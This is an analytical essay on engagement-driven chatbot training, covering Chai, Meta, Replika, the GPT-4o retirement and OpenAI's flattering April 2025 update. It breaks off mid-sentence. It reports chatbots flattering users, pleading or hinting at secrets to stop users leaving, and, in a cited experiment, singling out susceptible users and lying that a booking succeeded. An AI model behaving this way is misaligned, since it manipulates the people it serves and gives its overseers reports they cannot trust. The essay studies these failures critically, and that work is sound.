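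Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users would do. It tried five signals and kept two: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, which is nearly the same as Chai's label, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Meta drafted several replies to each real message and used these predictions to help choose the best-scoring ones as training data, so that the next version would learn to write such replies itself. Chai had only picked among drafts, without changing the chatbot itself.

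Meta measured the results in week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" was the average share of days on which a person used the characters. "Depth" was how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and version 13 the largest in depth, 19.4%. The paper reports that seven of the eight public versions improved on both measures, but its results table shows that only six did. Breadth fell slightly for version 8, well within the margin of error, and depth fell for version 12.

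Some of the gains came from new features. In version 10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, and the paper gives this as the main reason breadth rose by a further 2.1%.

### Version 12 and the 65% limit

Before each release, Meta checked how often its preference model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. For successful versions, this win rate had mostly been between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on messages from real users, but when Meta released it, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth barely changed.

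Conversations from Meta's internal testers had already provided a warning, as version 12 won only 43.7% of the time on them. Training had raised the chatbot's scores from the preference model in ways that people didn't care about. A preference model is reliable only for replies similar to those annotators judged in its training data. A chatbot trained against it for too long drifts towards unusual replies whose scores are little better than guesses.

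Nie and colleagues concluded from this that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. They write that all later versions followed this rule, but their table shows version 14, which had the best gain in breadth, at 68.1% on user messages. Elsewhere they give the ceiling as 70%. Another company should probably treat the number as a rule of thumb drawn from a single failure, and pay more attention to the gap between the two win rates.

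The account of version 12 is very good teaching material. It explains what happened, gives the warning signs in numbers and proposes a remedy, all of which a safety lesson also needs. But version 12 counted as a failure because people used the product less. If it had made people miserable but kept them chatting, Meta's breadth and depth measures would have shown a success.

### What users' reactions teach a chatbot

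The paper contains one finding close to a safety lesson. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common, so a model trained on those votes learned to favor flattery. The paper compares this with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, which had also learned from thumbs-up votes. The researchers decided to use such signals only to select training examples, never as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

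Meta's team probably ran into the problem by itself and later recognised it in OpenAI's account. Version 15, the last in the paper, came out in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its flattering update. So the citation of OpenAI's account probably isn't evidence that the lesson passed from a frontier lab to a social media firm.

A different team at Meta had gone further with users' reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users put a heart on about one in a thousand of its replies. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

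When training put a small weight on hearts, real users gave 9.7% more of them. Tripling that weight raised the increase to 28%, but the model's helpfulness scores fell further. Safety scores fell in both cases, partly because few people put a heart on a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse. When the team pushed the training too far, the model began to repeat "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat.

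A chatbot trained on hearts may learn to gush when users say goodbye, while one trained on Chai's label, which rewards continued conversation, may learn to keep them from leaving. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. If the chatbot wishes her good night and she leaves, its reply gets the bad label, however kind it was. If it hints at a secret and she asks what it is, the reply gets the good label.

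### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Lantern, the invented app whose character begged users to stay, has real counterparts. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. People who announce that they are leaving are therefore often the most involved.

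The researchers then tested six popular apps, 200 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. Two people independently judged whether the app's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers support for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

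In an experiment to test whether such answers work, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral answer or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the real apps. In a later experiment, other participants read the same manipulative answers, or a plain goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
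|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint of an untold secret increased the number of messages by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large effect for one sentence. The needy answer increased it by 0.43. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and sent short, angry retorts to the other answers. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed in either case. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite to the machine.

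Customers reacted badly to crude tactics, such as a chatbot pretending to grab their arm, but not to the most effective one, which was hinting at a secret. People who saw the hint were no more likely to want to quit the app than people who saw a plain goodbye. A company that relies on complaints and cancellations to find problems with its product would therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the hint.

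The experiments were short and the participants were paid, so the results can't show what happens to someone who hears such pleas every night for a year. They also can't show whether the behaviour came from training for engagement, a company's instructions to its characters, or imitation of clingy people in fiction. Engagement training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chai had published a method that could plausibly teach a chatbot to plead, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five.

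### When a few users move the average

Suppose an app has 100 users who each send 10 messages a day. After an update, two of them start sending 200 and the rest carry on as before. The average rises by 38%, from 10 to 13.8. Those two people may be in serious trouble, but on the company's dashboard it looks as if everybody likes the product much better.

The same arithmetic applies to Meta's best gain in depth, 19.4%, which could mean that everybody went from 10 messages to about 12, or that two users in a hundred went from 10 to 107 while the rest stayed at 10. Nie and colleagues give only the average and its margin of error, which can't distinguish between the two. Chai's cut-off at 100 messages, by contrast, removes the heaviest users from the average. In either case, a company would need to look at the whole distribution, especially the top 1%.

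Changes this lopsided can happen without anyone intending them. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. In each round of training, one language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up votes and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot behaved safely at first, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

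The chatbot could read in its notes that certain users were gullible, which may have made the experiment too easy. To check this, the researchers ran several follow-ups in which half of the users were susceptible. In one, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that people who liked red would reward bad advice and people who liked blue would not. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to learn from their answers which users were susceptible. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with the others.

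The obvious remedies worked only partly. The team mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a company more confident in a model that was still dangerous. The team also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped, but not always. In one task, the chatbot had learned to lie that a ticket booking had gone through when the booking system had failed. When trained on the filtered data, it stopped lying and talked people out of booking instead.

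The models were fairly small, and the booking task was unrealistic because the system failed every time. Heart reactions at Meta show that real people's responses can also conflict with safety. The companies that hold the conversation logs can best find out whether any chatbot on the market has learned to single out susceptible people.

### What the papers pass on about harm

A competent team could rebuild most of Chai's system from its paper, and could save months of trial and error by reading Meta's. It would learn which signals to collect, how many replies to draft, and how to tell when a preference model has stopped being reliable. It would learn far less about harm, for which Irvine and colleagues report no measure.

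Nie and colleagues describe a safety process in which automatic classifiers check new characters, users' messages, the chatbot's replies and the training data. Human reviewers look at doubtful characters, and every new model has to pass red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But Nie and colleagues don't report how often the characters produced unsafe replies, or whether the rate changed as engagement rose.

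"Instruction violations" fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but these were mostly cases of a character stepping out of its role rather than safety failures. False refusals, in which the chatbot turned down harmless requests, and a preachy tone also became less common. These are all real faults that users dislike, but they come from too much caution, so a team that counts only these will tend to make its chatbot more permissive.

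The paper names well-being as one of the product's purposes, but it reports no data on loneliness, sleep or emotional reliance, and nothing about users' ages. Meta may have measured more than it published. The paper cites a study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users and a classification of harmful behaviour by AI companions, both in a sentence about ways to evaluate chatbots' social abilities. The authors therefore knew of research on harm, but it did not visibly affect what they measured.

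Slingshot AI, the mental health company that makes the support chatbot Ash, has since published a version of the method with more attention to harm, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). Zhu, Cahn and colleagues cite the Meta paper on hearts and say they share its premise, so in this case the influence is documented. There may also be a personal link to Chai, since a Ziyi Zhu is named on papers from both companies, though these could be two people with the same name.

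Like Chai, Slingshot drafts several replies and picks the one it predicts will get the best reaction. But its model predicts 39 things about the user, such as whether they will gain an insight, complain, end the conversation or return days later, and the company can decide how much each should count. Slingshot tested different weightings on simulated users before using the system with real people.

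Rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that the researchers got from their full mixture of signals. Rewarding long messages from users drew out distress and brooding, while the full mixture increased positive feelings without increasing distress. The company then trained the chatbot itself to give the kind of replies the full mixture rewarded, and in a live test the new version also improved real users' retention.

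Slingshot has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it still counts retention as a goal, arguing that people have to come back to benefit. The most useful result for other companies may be that fewer signs of distress don't always mean users feel better. When the chatbot was rewarded for being agreeable, the simulated users showed fewer signs of distress but also wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that the users felt no better and had only stopped telling the chatbot what was wrong.

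## What did OpenAI learn from Replika, and did it keep the lesson?

OpenAI could observe emotional reliance two years before it released ChatGPT, because one of its early customers was a companion app. In 2020 Replika generated its characters' messages with GPT-3, a language model that other companies could pay OpenAI to use. According to The Decoder, Replika's maker, Luka, used a version with extra training for this task.

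### What OpenAI's staff saw in 2020

Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it. The New York Times later reconstructed their findings from interviews. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

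Those posts should have worried OpenAI because people were relying on a chatbot for their mental health, and an ordinary business decision about it could upset them badly.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model responded to people in that state by asking it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI had never trained it to act as a therapist.

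OpenAI staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The opponents had a reasonable case, since cutting people off from something that comforts them can also do harm. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, though people who like an app are also more likely to take part in a study of it.

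The developer Jason Rohrer made the same argument publicly in 2021, when OpenAI restricted what his chatbot, Samantha, could do. Futurism reported that he shut Samantha down and complained that "consenting adults" should be able to talk to an AI for their own purposes. He also said OpenAI was afraid a machine might tell its users to kill themselves, so the company's worries at the time apparently went beyond sex.

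Replika and OpenAI eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content.

### How a warning about attachment became a rule about sex

Adler traces the ban to a different customer, a text-based role-playing game. *Moral hazard*, an edited version of his essay in the Indian newspaper DT Next, reports that more than 30% of players' conversations were sexually explicit in the spring of 2021. Some involved children or violence, and sometimes the AI had steered the story that way itself. Adler, who led product safety at the time, says OpenAI debated for months before it banned erotic uses. By his account, the main problem was how attached users became, and OpenAI had no good tools for managing the risk. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* quotes the original essay on the "clear warning signs of users' intense emotional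 attachment to AI chatbots".

If Adler remembers this correctly, the staff noticed and understood the harm, but the rule they wrote covered only part of it. The rule banned adult content but didn't address attachment, so developers could follow it and still build a chatbot that people fell in love with.

OpenAI later did something close to this. Its Model Behavior team spent years changing ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to a warm, empathetic friend's, without breaking a rule about erotica. The old memos may have contained the reasons for the rule, but new employees would have had to know that the memos existed. People outside OpenAI could read the rule but not the discussion behind it.

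OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2024. A new voice mode prompted the study, after outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. One researcher described the project to The New York Times as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". But OpenAI's staff had seen Replika's users in distress four years earlier. In the spring of 2025, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but still not for signs of psychological distress.

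Krueger told The Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had argued for caution in 2020, so she has an interest in having been right. But Rodichev, who worked for Replika, also describes users falling in love. The documented failure is that OpenAI did not apply the lesson to ChatGPT. One innocent explanation is that Replika sold companionship, while ChatGPT began as a demonstration of a helpful assistant. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, expects most people to have an assistant and a separate companion by 2030, but says they use ChatGPT for both for now, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

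### What Replika learned in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It cited reports that Replika gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to sexual content, according to Lincoln Daily News' *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*. The app had no age check and asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

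Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play everywhere without warning its users. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

Kuyda said that neither the Italian order nor investors had caused the change, and that she wanted to limit the app to "PG-13 romance". The timing makes this hard to fully believe. But an order about Italians' data didn't require Luka to change the app in every other country, so she may well have wanted the change anyway.

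Seven weeks after the order, Luka let users switch back to their old companion if they had joined before 1 February. This was a sensible compromise because it spared people who were already attached without encouraging new users to form the same kind of attachment. Luka also launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic and sexual relationships. Kuyda told Fortune (2023) that the main app had to be safe and commercially acceptable for most of its users.

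In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million for unlawfully processing personal data and for having no age checks.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mentioned mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
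| Posts that mentioned a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about a quarter to well over a third. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the loss of erotic role-play is the likely cause. The researchers also read 100 posts their software had classed as sad, and in 40 of them the writer was grieving for a companion that seemed gone. People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, so these numbers don't measure how common such grief was among all users.

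Refunds came up five times as often as mental health. A company that watches only its revenue will therefore notice this kind of mistake, whereas it might never notice the harm from a chatbot that pleads with people to stay. But it may conclude that it should never take anything away, and then struggle to remove a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

In an experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. About half imagined that the update made their companion cold towards them, and the rest that it changed nothing. The average rating was 51 for a cold companion and 8 for an unchanged one. When the company also offered to restore the old companion, the average for a cold one fell to 39.

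Another of their experiments tested updates that improve the product. People who imagined a companion with better language skills expected to mourn only a little more than people who imagined no change (an average of 21 against 14). The average was 40 among people who imagined that the companion could also talk to thousands more people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them. Users may mourn after an upgrade that seems to damage the relationship, even when they agree that the new version is more capable.

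### GPT-4o and the people who missed it

That study had been public for eight months when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as a joke, so the company probably did not expect people to mourn the model.

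One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Speakers of other languages grieved too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, describes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked for the option to choose the old model again.

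*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and some expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

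Of the posts that included complaints about a loss of choice, 27.7% also included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They weren't clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that choice and attachment are separate problems, and that letting users keep the old model might reduce the protest more than the grief. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate.

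OpenAI could have expected all this from Replika's experience in 2023, or from what its own staff had seen in 2020 when Replika began charging for erotic messages. The lesson had spread further than most, because outside researchers had published it in a paper with "lessons" in its title. Replika's chief executive had even worked with them to post one of their surveys. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI considered the lesson before the launch. They may have known of the study and thought it applied only to apps that sell romance.

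OpenAI did have a good reason to move people off GPT-4o. It said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, and in April it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in November that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon. The lessons of 2020 and 2023 therefore conflicted. A company should stop offering a model that people depend on in an unhealthy way, but removing it will hurt those people most.

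In September OpenAI tried a compromise. Users could still choose GPT-4o, but ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. This may well have protected someone in a crisis, but to users attached to GPT-4o it probably felt much like Replika's "let's change the subject", because the companion changed just when the conversation became personal.

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with about two weeks' notice. Most users could not go back to it, but they had had six months to try its successors and could choose among several personalities, such as "friendly" and "quirky". OpenAI had kept part of the lesson about withdrawing a model, though it had probably learned it from its own users in August rather than from Replika.

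How much more OpenAI owed its users depends on what they lost. Users said the newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested successive models, disputes this. It also reports a researcher's warning that tuning a model to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. If protests always succeeded, the models people depended on most would stay in use the longest, whether or not those models were good for them. Lai proposes ways to make a model's retirement easier for users, such as archives or a means of carrying parts of the relationship over to a new model, without keeping the old one running forever.

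### The adult mode that OpenAI announced and shelved

OpenAI began loosening its rules on erotica before it released GPT-5. In February 2025 it changed its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. The company described this as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). In August, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had been tempted to add a "sex bot avatar", which would "juice growth", but had resisted.

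Two months later, on 14 October, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so it could relax its restrictions.

There is a fair case for this change of policy. By Adler's own account, the 2021 ban was a decision to wait until OpenAI had the tools to manage the risk, and by late 2025 it had new ones. It was searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and planned to verify users' ages. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, whereas GPT-3 had given Krueger detailed guidance on dangerous subjects. OpenAI also ran ChatGPT itself, so it could watch for and fix problems more directly than in a customer's app. The argument that adults should decide for themselves was also as good in 2025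 as it had been in 2020.

The case is weaker on the risk that, according to Adler, led to the ban. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested GPT-5, it did much better than before in simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. The Stanford psychiatrists found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Attachment also builds up over time, and erotic role-play could plausibly strengthen it. The new safeguards also can't explain why OpenAI loosened its rules in February, since most of the safeguards didn't exist yet, although an erotic short story is less likely to create an attachment than a chatbot that plays the user's lover.

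OpenAI also announced its erotica feature before saying it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. Adler, who had left the company by then, wrote that OpenAI should "show its work". When it published figures on users' mental health later that month, he called them a great first step but noted that they included no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody could tell whether things had improved.

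OpenAI was under commercial pressure too. The same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman had predicted in August that something similar to erotica would increase growth, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted erotica for that reason.

OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. This is close to the reason Adler gives for the 2021 ban, and it suggests that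 OpenAI did not have enough evidence in October to know whether the feature was safe.

OpenAI had therefore kept the ban but forgotten the reason for it, and remembered only after several groups objected. Adler's essay had publicized the reason again, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's mind at the company. In September 2026 the plan had no release date and the existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

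OpenAI now has a rule for teenagers that directly addresses attachment. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The rule doesn't cover adults, including many of the people who mourned GPT-4o or their Replika.

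## Why did OpenAI release a flattering model when flattery was already being measured?

In April 2025, a few months before so many users mourned GPT-4o, an update embarrassed OpenAI by making the model praise almost anything users told it. Researchers had already been measuring sycophancy for more than two years, and flattery was against OpenAI's own guidelines for its models.

### How Anthropic measured sycophancy

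In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that a model trained to win human approval might seek it in ways nobody wanted. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic built a test for this in 2022. In each question, an imaginary user describes their background and beliefs, and asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of questions on which the model sides with the user. Other researchers still use these questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished versions of three openly available models sided with the user 92% to 94% of the time.

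*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from a second Anthropic team, used more natural conversations to test five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more kindly on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. The team also asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers, and Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

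The team then looked for a cause in the ratings used to train such assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that paid workers had compared and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then calculated which features predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

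Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had learned some of this preference. It scored a persuasive answer that confirmed a user's misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

Another company could therefore expect that rewarding a model for people's approval would sometimes favour agreement, and could test for the problem with the team's published questions and code.

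Research from 2026 suggests that approval is only part of the cause. Yang and colleagues tested three models after each stage of training and found them about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as they were at the end. Training on preferences made them more sycophantic in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But the models were fairly small, and none had learned from the votes of hundreds of millions of users.

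Those votes may be riskier than paid workers' ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared several sets of human ratings. Overall, people only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, often because the user was right. But when a user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 3 percentage points more often than it lost among paid workers, and 23 points more often among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. This may be because visitors were often judging replies to their own problems, as OpenAI's users do when they click thumbs-up.

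### What OpenAI's own study found

OpenAI knew about sycophancy well before April 2025. Its Model Spec said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported. In February 2025 members of its Model Behavior team told The Verge that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*.

In March, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the study of emotional attachment that ChatGPT's new voice mode had prompted. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,076 survey responses, including 1,743 from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did.

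The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs of emotion, such as pet names or requests for comfort. Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed almost none, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The second half of the project was a trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The 981 people who finished used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for nearly 28 minutes.

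People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. Voice mode, which had caused the concern, mattered less. For the same amount of use, people who talked to ChatGPT did slightly better than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

People who had used companion apps before the trial also ended up more dependent on ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues suggest that these users may have brought their habits with them. OpenAI therefore had evidence that experience with companion apps was relevant to its product, at least for people who used both.

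The trial can't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to chat. Time spent chatting explained only about 5% of the differences in how people's social lives changed. The trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, and more than 60% of the recruits did not finish.

The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. The New York Times reported that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, when reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

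The colleagues had a point about the evidence, but a break reminder is easy to build and remove, so OpenAI didn't need proof that heavy use caused loneliness before trying one. It could have run an A/B test and asked both groups how they were sleeping. However, a reminder that worked would also have shortened people's sessions, which may have made it less attractive to a team that followed usage closely.

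Phang and colleagues had also given two warnings that applied to the next update. They warned that models may flatter users to earn better ratings, citing the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it. They also wrote that effects on a small group might not show up in platform-wide averages, and advised companies to study their heaviest users. OpenAI's researchers published these warnings about a month before the company released a model that it had trained on users' ratings and approved on the basis of averages.

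### How the version called HH won

OpenAI prepared many candidates for the April update and ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The New York Times reported, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return the next day.

HH differed partly because OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, according to its postmortem. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

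A reward can lose influence without being changed itself if its share of the total score shrinks. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' votes give them 5 and 9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

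Chai and Meta had also let customers' reactions shape their chatbots, and OpenAI was already training GPT-4o to please its users before it added the thumbs-up reward in April. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

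Before the release, the Model Behavior team chatted with HH and said that it felt off because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's postmortem gives a slightly different account, in which nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' concerns.

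OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mainly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests or give bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

The A/B test could have detected harm to a small group if OpenAI had looked for it. Suppose 100,000 people try the old model, another 100,000 try the new one, and 150 people in the first group (0.15%) show signs of unhealthy attachment. If the new model doubles this to 300, the average rating will hardly move, but counting the cases would show a difference far too large to be chance. OpenAI was comparing ratings and patterns of use, so a larger test would have made it more confident in HH without revealing the problem.

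OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The previous version, from late March, was called GG. OpenAI's postmortem describes it as giving "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to The New York Times these included GG. OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier version, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains.

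GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused, since some people would have become ill anyway, but ChatGPT did encourage the delusions of several people in the group. It told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

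The postmortem is still one of the most useful documents any of these companies has published about a failure. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had mainly said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison criticised that statement as thin but compared the longer postmortem to a good report on a system outage. A rival could learn from the postmortem which reward caused trouble, which tests missed the problem and whose advice OpenAI should have followed.

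OpenAI's account leaves out two facts that a rival would also need. The first is that users came back more often with HH, the sycophantic model. OpenAI wrote only that they seemed to like it, and the public learned about the retention result from employees who spoke to reporters. The second is that HH's replacement was also too flattering, which the public learned partly from Altman's post.

### What OpenAI changed

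In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, an opt-in early trial for users, and fuller notes on each update's known faults. These promises address the HH decision quite precisely.

In October OpenAI also improved GPT-5, GPT-4o's replacement, with the help of more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI then published estimates of how many people were in trouble, along with test results:

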